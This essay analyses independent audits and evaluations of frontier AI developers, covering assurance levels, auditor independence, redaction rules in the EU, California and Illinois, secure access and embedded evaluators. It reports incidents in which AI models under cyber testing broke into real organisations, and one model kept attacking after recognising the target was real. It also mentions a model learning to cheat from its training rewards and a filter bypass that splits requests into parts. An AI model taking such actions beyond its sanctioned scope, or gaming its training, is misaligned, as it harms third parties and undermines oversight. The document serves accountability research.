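Some companies may not produce an audit. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a factory for failing to file one, about 30% of the factories in the trial filed none in a given year. Some of these factories had closed or disputed that the rule covered them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the same problem on a larger scale. Employers that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote must get a yearly audit for racial and gender bias and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

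The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or concluded that it does not apply. The frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem by using training compute and revenue to determine when they apply.

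The EU's Digital Services Act takes a stricter approach. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The first reports, most of them by large accounting firms, appeared in late 2024 and recorded failures as well as compliance. Auditors can therefore report failures by the clients who pay them, at least when the report is public and a regulator will read it. But without routine back-checks, it is hard to know how much these auditors missed.

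### Four levels of assurance

An audit means little to readers unless they know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor mostly trusts what the company says, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss |
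|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of the model, its chain of thought, control over the safety filters, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | At least several months | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
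| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

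An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company had followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out large secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

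They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by mid-year and would cost roughly $1 million or more each. They considered AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

METR's evaluation of Sol roughly fits AAL-1. The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place, because the investigators had interviews and raw transcripts, which suit a higher level, but only six days and a narrow set of questions. The compulsory schemes are also hard to place, because the Illinois audit covers mainly the company side of AAL-2, while outside testing under the EU's Code covers mainly the model side. A developer would come close to AAL-2 if it let one auditor do both, which neither Illinois nor the EU requires.

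### How many assessors there are and who pays them

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who can do this work. In their survey, Brundage and colleagues name four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular), two government bodies (the British and American institutes), and three organisations that specialise in attacking safeguards (FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs). The list is incomplete, but the field is small, since these nine organisations cover so much of its activity. The paper recommends public reports at least every quarter on how much auditing capacity exists and how good it is.

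When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, companies had given these assessors fairly little time and access. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days. Assessors rarely if ever saw training data, and a company that shared the model's chain of thought might provide a few fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind every answer. Some companies would not promise to keep the assessors' questions out of future training.

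Evaluators also lost time to practical problems. Usage limits were too low, and bugs appeared only after hours of testing. A developer might update the model halfway through, which could invalidate the earlier results, or might switch to a weaker version without telling anyone when its servers were busy. A good mandate would therefore also have to guarantee that the model doesn't change during testing.

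Relying on a few clients for income also threatens an auditor's independence. Accounting rules often treat a client as a risk to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, at equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each and exceed the limit with all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI. Doing other work for the same client would increase the auditor's reliance on it. Enron paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an unfavourable audit could have cost the firm more than the audit fee.

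Many of the people best qualified to audit AI developers have worked for them and still own shares in them. Excluding them all would leave too few experts, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let others on the team do so if they disclose it. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on a way of paying auditors that does not depend directly on the client.

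Refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent. METR took no money for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needs OpenAI's goodwill to see the next model. An auditor in Gujarat could measure a factory's smoke once inside, but an AI assessor depends on the developer throughout for the model, the logs and the people who can explain them. A central fund would remove the financial pressure on AI assessors, but they would also need a legal right of access that the developer could not withdraw after a bad report.

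Random assignment would be difficult with so few assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and they all did roughly the same work. A lottery among nine AI groups could send a biosecurity specialist to test a model's hacking abilities. Regulators could instead keep a list of qualified teams for each type of risk and choose from it themselves. This would also make it harder for a developer to claim the EU Code's exemption for those who search for a qualified assessor and fail to find one.

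Back-checking would be easier to introduce, because a small team could repeat a fifth of the results. In the Gujarat trial, the back-checks were done by colleges that never audited the factories in the sample, so they had no clients among them to protect. AISI could do the back-checks for frontier models, and so could university laboratories if they had the computing power and secure access. Auditors would not know which results the second team would repeat, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

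## How the mandates treat trade secrets and publication

Even an excellent assessment prevents little harm if the people who could act on the findings never read them. A law can give an assessor broad access but limit what the regulator and the public may read afterwards, or do the reverse. The Illinois auditor may read a developer's unredacted documents, but the developer can black out parts of the audit report before the state sees it. A researcher with free access under the EU's Code of Practice sees much less of the company, but can normally publish findings about the model's behavior within about six weeks.

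### The companies' case for secrecy

Developers have a commercial reason to keep evaluation findings private. As Maienza explains in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era*, an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trains its systems rather than in its source code. A rival that learns how a company selected its training data can copy the method without stealing any files. An honest evaluation may accidentally reveal such details, for instance when an assessor explains why a model resists one kind of attack but not another.

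The other reason to withhold information is security, since details of a safeguard can help attackers get around it. Those details usually lose most of their value once the developer repairs the safeguard, though they may still work on other companies' models. A trade secret such as a training method, by contrast, can stay valuable for years.

Both reasons are stronger arguments against publishing a finding than against showing it to a regulator. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to separate publication from disclosure to a regulator. He points to competition cases, where European courts can use "confidentiality rings" that let a small group of people read sensitive evidence but not pass it on.

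### The EU gives most of the detail to the regulator

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the people who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, lists the interests they should protect, which include trade secrets, confidential business information, public security and the effective implementation of the Act. Officials therefore have to protect a company's secrets while still enforcing the Act.

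Gauci argues that a regulator may have to go to court before it can read anything, because authorities may request only strictly necessary data and a company can claim secrecy with little proof. He contrasts this with a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a credit-scoring company that refused to explain how it had scored someone. On his reading, the court held that trade secrets do not automatically justify a refusal, and that an authority or a court, not the company, must weigh the interests. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

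The ruling concerned a person's rights under data protection law, so it supports Gauci's argument only by analogy. He also wrote before the Commission had its enforcement powers or the detailed rules that let it demand source code and model weights. According to Mondaq, when the Commission formally requests information, it must warn the developer of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that replied with heavily redacted documents would therefore risk a fine. But Gauci's concern about delay still applies, because a company can dispute whether a request is strictly necessary while its model stays on sale.

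Companies that signed the Code have mostly given up the argument that trade secrets justify withholding information from the AI Office. Under Measure 7.7, they give the Office their Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. That exception could matter for American developers, who might have to leave out the results of classified tests by their own government.

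The report must contain all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and describe the limits of the safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. If an attack succeeds in 3% of attempts, there is an 86% chance that five samples will include no successes. The AI Office can ask for more, and 100 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Developers must also supply any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, but they choose those runs themselves.

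### What evaluators may publish in the EU

Evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets, but the Code does not define the term or specify who settles disputes about what it covers.

Under Measure 7.4, evaluators do not lose control over publishing their findings when the developer attaches their reports to the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The measure does not override a contract in which an evaluator has already promised not to publish without the developer's consent.

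Such a contract could keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office, because the developer has to attach the report only if existing confidentiality obligations allow. The developer would still have to describe the results, so officials would learn of a failure, but in the words of the company that wants to sell the model. The Code's one partial remedy is to let evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received, in place of the developer's description. An evaluator who had only three days could therefore report that to officials.

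Measure 3.5 of the Code, which covers researchers' free access after release, limits delays in publication to 30 business days from the day the developer learns of the findings. The developer may take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code sets no maximum for the longer delay and does not specify who decides whether it is necessary.

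Appendix 3.5, which governs testing before release, requires evaluators to protect secrets but sets no similar limit on how long a developer may hold back their findings. Measure 3.5's protection against retaliation doesn't cover these evaluators either. They may therefore know more about a model's dangers than later researchers do, but have a weaker right to speak about them. An evaluator with a strong reputation can negotiate better terms, but a small group that needs the contract probably cannot.

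Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The measure sets no deadline and does not require signatories to mark what they removed, so a reader may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

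### California lets developers redact, but makes them say so

Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a developer may redact its published framework or transparency report only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The EU's Code allows companies to remove "sensitive commercial information," which is a broader term than "trade secrets."

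The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the hidden text for five years. A reader might usefully learn, for example, that the company removed two paragraphs about attacks on its filter for cybersecurity reasons. The EU's Code does not require developers to describe or justify redactions.

Large developers only have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and results. Leaving an awkward finding out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to describe or justify the omission. The ban on materially false or misleading statements gives some protection. For example, a company that knew of a successful attack on its filter could not safely write that the filter had withstood every attack, though it could still write that it had tested the filter extensively.

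SB 53 gives the state no separate right to the unredacted versions of these documents, so officials read the same transparency report as everyone else. The law exempts the confidential filings (incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports) from public records requests. The legislature justified this by saying that the filings might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, without citing trade secrets as a reason. But the exemption covers the whole of each report, including passages that pose neither risk.

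Officials may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Legislators might therefore see reports that journalists could not.

### Illinois opens the records and then closes the report

Under the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, a developer may protect trade secrets, confidential business information, security or public safety by restricting an auditor from taking notes and from copying, keeping or removing materials. The developer may also require confidentiality.

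These conditions reduce leaks, but they can also weaken the audit. An auditor who could not keep a copy of a damaging test log would have little evidence if the company later disputed the finding. A second team checking the audit would have the same problem. The Act also has no exception that lets an auditor break a confidentiality promise to warn the state, and its whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees. Other laws might protect an auditor, but the auditor would need legal advice to find out.

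The developer may redact the published audit report on the same grounds as in California, and must again describe and justify what it removes. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* accordingly refers to "redacted audit reports". The Act also lets the developer redact the copy it must give officials on request, although the description of this requirement in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) could suggest that officials receive the full report.

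Illinois still has an advantage over California, because the auditor rather than the developer writes the audit report. The developer can withhold a finding only by blacking it out, which readers can see, and giving a reason. The exemption from public records requests also covers the auditor's working papers, if officials ever obtain them.

### One broken safeguard under each law

Suppose a model has a filter meant to block help with cyberattacks. An outside tester finds that users can get past it by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. The tester tells the developer, and nobody has yet used the trick to cause harm. In California and Illinois, the developer has hired the tester voluntarily.

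| Where and when | When the regulator learns of it | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, before release** | By release day, or up to 15 business days later | Perhaps from a summary with no deadline; the tester's right to publish depends on its contract |
| **EU, after release** | When the developer updates its Model Report, if the failure is serious enough | Normally within 30 business days, if the tester chooses to publish |
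| **California** | On release day, if the developer mentions it in its transparency report | At the same time, from the same report |
| **Illinois, from 2028** | As in California, or within 30 days of a yearly audit report that mentions it | At the same time, with redactions |

In the EU, a developer that needs those extra days must explain in an interim report why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the outside evaluators influenced its decision. Officials might therefore know that the evaluators had raised a problem but not yet know how the attack worked.

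If the tester finds the trick after release and the finding materially undermines the developer's argument that the model is safe, the developer must update its Model Report. Under the Code, the developer has a "reasonable" time to do this, then five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update. The tester could presumably tell the AI Office sooner, since a private warning to a regulator is not publication, but the Code does not require or expressly protect such a warning.

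This finding could well fall under the exception to the 30-day limit, too. The developer could argue, often correctly, that publishing a working attack would increase the risk. But if the filter were hard to repair, the developer could repeat that argument month after month, and a tester who published anyway would lose the Code's protection against retaliation. A sensible compromise would let the tester announce on day 30 that the filter fails, but withhold the method.

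In California, whether anyone outside the company learns of a failure found in testing can depend on when it is found. A failure found before release belongs in the summary of results if the test was part of the risk assessment under the developer's framework. If the tester finds it a week after release, the developer does not have to publish another transparency report until it releases a new or substantially modified model. The failure probably does not count as a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. SB 53 also does not stop the developer from using a contract to keep the tester quiet.

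Illinois also requires an audit, and the auditor may find the tester's report in the company's files. If the tester found the trick in March 2028 and the auditor delivered a report in January 2029, the state and the public might learn of it in February, 11 months after the discovery. The auditor would have a reason to mention the trick only if it bore on compliance, for instance if the developer had promised to fix such failures within a month or had told the public that the filter worked.

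### Whether a summary is enough

The usual compromise is to give the regulator the full documents and the public a summary. The EU's Code comes close to this for the companies that signed it. In the American states, officials generally see only the redacted documents that the public sees, although officials have the least reason to misuse trade secrets. California and Illinois could instead give a few named officials the full text under the confidentiality rules they already apply to incident reports.

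Even a regulator with the full text may overlook a problem or prefer not to act on it, so the public summary is a check on the regulator as well as the company. Critics of redaction have a good case here. A company could write that its safeguards "withstood most attacks" whether 51% or 99% of the attacks failed, and omit the exact figure for security reasons even though it would not help an attacker much.

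A summary can be informative without being dangerous. The developer in the example could write: "One method got past our filter in 40 of 100 attempts. After a repair, the same testers succeeded in 2 of 100." Customers and rival experts would learn how bad the problem was and whether the company dealt with it, but not how to repeat the attack or anything about how the company trained the model.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access alone would not solve the problem, even for regulators. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a common public taxonomy of these decisions, which would make them visible without prescribing what companies choose.

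Her complaint is partly out of date for signatories of the Code, who must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request. But the public cannot make such a request, and without common categories officials would struggle to compare companies' answers. Her proposal would reveal little of commercial value, because "we stopped after two days" is hardly a trade secret. That statement would not show whether two days was enough, but a reader who saw that a competitor had spent six weeks could ask.

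Somebody who has read the full report should also check the summary. In Illinois, the auditor is the obvious choice and could state whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view of the company. OpenAI's contract with Apollo already allows something similar, so on this point it offers readers more than the Illinois law does.

None of these rules requires a developer to restore redacted passages after it fixes the fault, even if the reason for redacting them no longer applies. In California, the developer may destroy the redacted text after five years, possibly before anyone outside the company has read it.

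## Whether deep access can be given securely

Redaction protects a secret only after an assessor has seen it. By then, a careless or dishonest assessor could have copied a file, misused the model or let a test run out of control. A law can sensibly require deep testing only if security measures can keep these risks small.

### Four dangers at different depths

*Theft of the weights*, a risk that comes with the deepest access, is the hardest loss to undo. An assessor who holds the weights could pass them on or lose them to a hacker. Charnock and colleagues warn that even someone without the weights who can read a model's activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including the weights.

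*Misuse of a helpful-only version* requires only the ability to send prompts. Charnock and colleagues class access to such versions as black-box access, along with ordinary prompting.

Any successful test can lead to *leaks of dangerous findings*. An assessor's notes are more useful to criminals if the assessor has studied the filters closely or trained the model further to bring out harmful abilities. A company's own test transcripts may contain details about particular pathogens, so an auditor who reads them could leak something dangerous without ever using the model.

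*Harm to third parties* happens when a model under test attacks a real system. The risk depends on whether the model can reach the internet and whether its filters are on. Letting the tester see the model's activations hardly changes it.

Legislators who distrust outside evaluators might want to let them only send prompts to the model. That would prevent most thefts of weights, but it would do little about the other three dangers unless the law also kept the filters on, and then the evaluators could not measure what the model is able to do.

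### The tests that went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs led to break-ins at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. Two of the victims had not noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

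Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and other credentials from one company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's network. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

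Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, supplied the test environments, and Anthropic wrote the instructions. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had their normal safety training, but Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it uses on its public products. It believes these safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

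Anthropic says both companies were at fault, since either could have checked the connections before testing began or watched the logs during the tests. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, so the open connection does not fully explain what happened.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. The halt was sensible, but a developer that isn't testing its models cannot learn how dangerous they are becoming.

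The UK's AISI ran its July tests with internet access switched on, so it is at least partly responsible for Sol's unsanctioned actions in them. But AISI's monitoring detected data leaving a test system, while Anthropic found its own breaches only by reviewing old transcripts.

Excluding outside testers would not have removed this danger, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Outside testers do add one weak point, because two organisations have to agree on who checks what.

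None of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed involved stolen weights, and Charnock and colleagues cite no theft of weights through an assessor. But when they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model, so there had been little opportunity for such a theft.

### Access levels for the EU's Code

Under the Code of Practice, evaluators get "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard.

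| Level | What the evaluator can use | When it might suit | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Prompts, the chain of thought, a helpful-only version, control over the filters, basic information about training and safeguards | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk | Misuse of the unprotected model |
| **AL2** | Also further training on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each output word, the filters' responses, details of how the company ran its tests | A large gain in capability | Clues to the model's size and design; records of ways past its safeguards |
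| **AL3** | Also activations, gradients, direct access to the filters, full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | Reconstruction of parts of the model; loss of trade secrets |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third. The researchers matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, which they expect to revise as practices change.

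They do not assign a fixed set of security measures to each level. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because existing tools and confidentiality agreements can probably handle the remaining risks. Among other cases, they suggest AL3 where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support it, though those tools may not yet work well for very large computations.

Even AL1 needs substantial security, because its evaluators can use a helpful-only version of the model with the filters off.

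A developer can also adjust the kinds of access separately. If it mainly worries that a rival will learn its training methods, it could let evaluators train and probe the model while telling them little about how it was built. This would not suit a company audit, which depends on the records, but it could work well for a test of dangerous abilities.

### How to give depth without a copy

The simplest protection is to keep the model on the developer's servers and give the assessor an interface for sending instructions and receiving results, so that the assessor never holds the weights. Such an interface can allow much more than chat, including further training of the model and some measurements of its internals.

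The developer can also limit how much data leaves its servers. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each. If the interface released at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than five years to extract a full copy. Someone who only reads the model's answers would hardly notice the limit, because a gigabyte holds well over 100 million words.

Activations take up far more space. If this model had 100 layers with 10,000 activations each, recording them all would take about two megabytes per word fragment. The assessor would reach the daily limit after 500 fragments, or roughly a page of text. For deep testing, it therefore makes more sense to run the analysis on the developer's servers and export only the results.

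Assessors can also work on the developer's premises. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak with some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building.

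The two researchers still found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, so useful work is possible under strict physical security. The terms for publication were worse, since OpenAI received a 61-page report but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose those redactions independently.

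Charnock and colleagues list other precautions that are common in older industries. A company can give assessors accounts that expire automatically, let them see only what their task requires, and record which files they open. It can screen visitors and make them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions take staff time, which the company can reduce by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation.

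Confidential computing goes further by processing data inside a protected part of a computer chip. The hardware keeps the data hidden from whoever runs the machine and can prove which program is running. In principle, an evaluator could test a model there without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. That is encouraging, but a short benchmark is much easier to run this way than weeks of attempts to break into a network. Charnock and colleagues also note that current methods require all parties to be online at the same time.

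A developer that cannot see an evaluator's questions also cannot notice if the evaluator asks the model for help with a real attack. Someone else, such as a second team at the evaluator's organisation, would have to watch for misuse.

### Security conditions in the EU and Illinois

Under Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code, developers must guard against the security risks of deeper access, and evaluators must have suitable information security to qualify.

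Appendix 4.4 also requires developers to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. This makes sense for evaluators who work with a model's internals. But the rule would probably not cover an evaluator who only sends prompts to a helpful-only version, although that person could do serious harm.

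Other parts of Appendix 4 protect the unreleased weights. Samwald and colleagues call for a register of everywhere the developer stores them, encryption and, as appropriate, confidential computing. At least every six months, developers must check who and what has permission to access the weights. They should limit the number of people who can use interfaces with weaker protection, which could restrict the size of an evaluation team.

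These rules give much less protection to outsiders whose systems a model might attack during a test. Appendix 4.4 requires isolated environments (sandboxes) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. Neither Appendix 4.4 nor Appendix 3.5 specifically requires anyone to confirm that a hacking test is disconnected from the internet, the check that Anthropic and Irregular missed.

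One of the Code's protections for evaluators could make such an accident harder to notice. Developers may not undermine outside tests by storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. This keeps the test questions secret, but Anthropic thinks real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped it find the problem sooner. An evaluator that refuses permission should therefore have to monitor the test and alert the developer if the model reaches a real system.

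Illinois's SB 315 mainly protects documents, by letting the developer restrict what an auditor may note down or copy. Its criteria for auditors cover expertise and finances but not computer security, so if an auditor's security is weak, the developer has to compensate with these restrictions.

This is reasonable for a compliance audit, which mostly involves reading records. If Illinois later required auditors to repeat capability tests, it would also need rules on vetting the testers and on isolating and monitoring the tests, because a reading room can't provide those safeguards.

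### The promise to let evaluators inside

Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised on 12 September to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised similar access. The idea is to give evaluators the company's own tools and let them follow its work day to day, so they do not have to take sensitive material elsewhere.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators would watch models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly with employees. The companies had not yet worked out the details.

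AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though it thinks funding should eventually come from a common fund or from governments. In a letter published the same day, more than 100 researchers said embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture would struggle to meet.

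In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of the models' architecture. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

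UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on related risks. But METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

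OpenAI's November agreements involve more organisations but give them less freedom. Apollo has a team of six for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo can interview, and Apollo may suggest additions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

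The other three agreements are also narrow, according to Zvi. METR will first study one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which is the main task of an Illinois auditor.

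Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This matters because staff may discuss a problem there long before anyone writes a formal report. There is a fair security argument for withholding the messages, since they would also contain personal matters and unrelated trade secrets. But OpenAI could let assessors use a company laptop to search only the channels relevant to their questions. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

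Strict rules on information can also discourage employees from speaking to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees this autumn, saying that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer assessors' questions. A written rule on what staff may tell assessors would protect employees and the company's secrets.

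Anthropic's terms for METR suggest that many of OpenAI's limits are choices rather than technical necessities. But it is too early to call Anthropic's approach safe, because the METR team has been inside Anthropic for only a short time and a leak could take months to notice.

### Which objections remain

The objection about stolen weights is much weaker if assessors never hold a copy. In the earlier illustration, sharing a model with nine assessors raised the yearly risk of a leak from 1% to almost 10%, because each assessor was assumed to be as likely to leak it as the developer. If the weights stayed on the developer's servers and each assessor added only 0.1%, the total would be about 1.9%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how where the model is kept can matter more than how many people test it. The objection is still serious for AL3, because few outsiders have tested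 the precautions at that depth of access.

Developers' own tests have also harmed third parties, so the risk of such harm is not a good reason to exclude outside evaluators. The most useful remedies are ordinary precautions. Before each hacking test, someone should confirm that the network is closed, tell the model which systems it may attack, and assign a person to stop the test if it goes wrong. If a test needs the open internet to be realistic, the tester should have to explain why the benefit justifies the risk.

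Misuse of a helpful-only version is harder to prevent. An assessor who works through an interface can't copy the model but can still ask it for help with a crime. Background checks and logs would deter most people, and a second evaluator could be required to approve the riskiest prompts. These measures wouldn't reliably stop dishonest assessors who worked together, but a developer's own employees could also collude.

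What evaluators remember will be the hardest information for companies to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies worry about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. One precaution under discussion is having company employees watch the evaluators work. An observer might notice an evaluator copying a file, but could also discourage a worried engineer from speaking frankly. Evaluators should therefore have the right to hold some interviews in private.

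Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a reasonable limit for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI when there are very few other evaluators. METR could protect most secrets by using a separate team for each company, and it would still be able to compare them.

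Finally, the information a company most wants to hide may be what an assessor needs. A description of how OpenAI rewarded a model during training could help a competitor, but it could also explain why the model learned to cheat. Laptops and secure rooms can control where an assessor reads it, but somebody still has to decide whether the assessor may read it. OpenAI decides under its agreement with Apollo, whereas EU law lets the Commission decide in its own evaluations.
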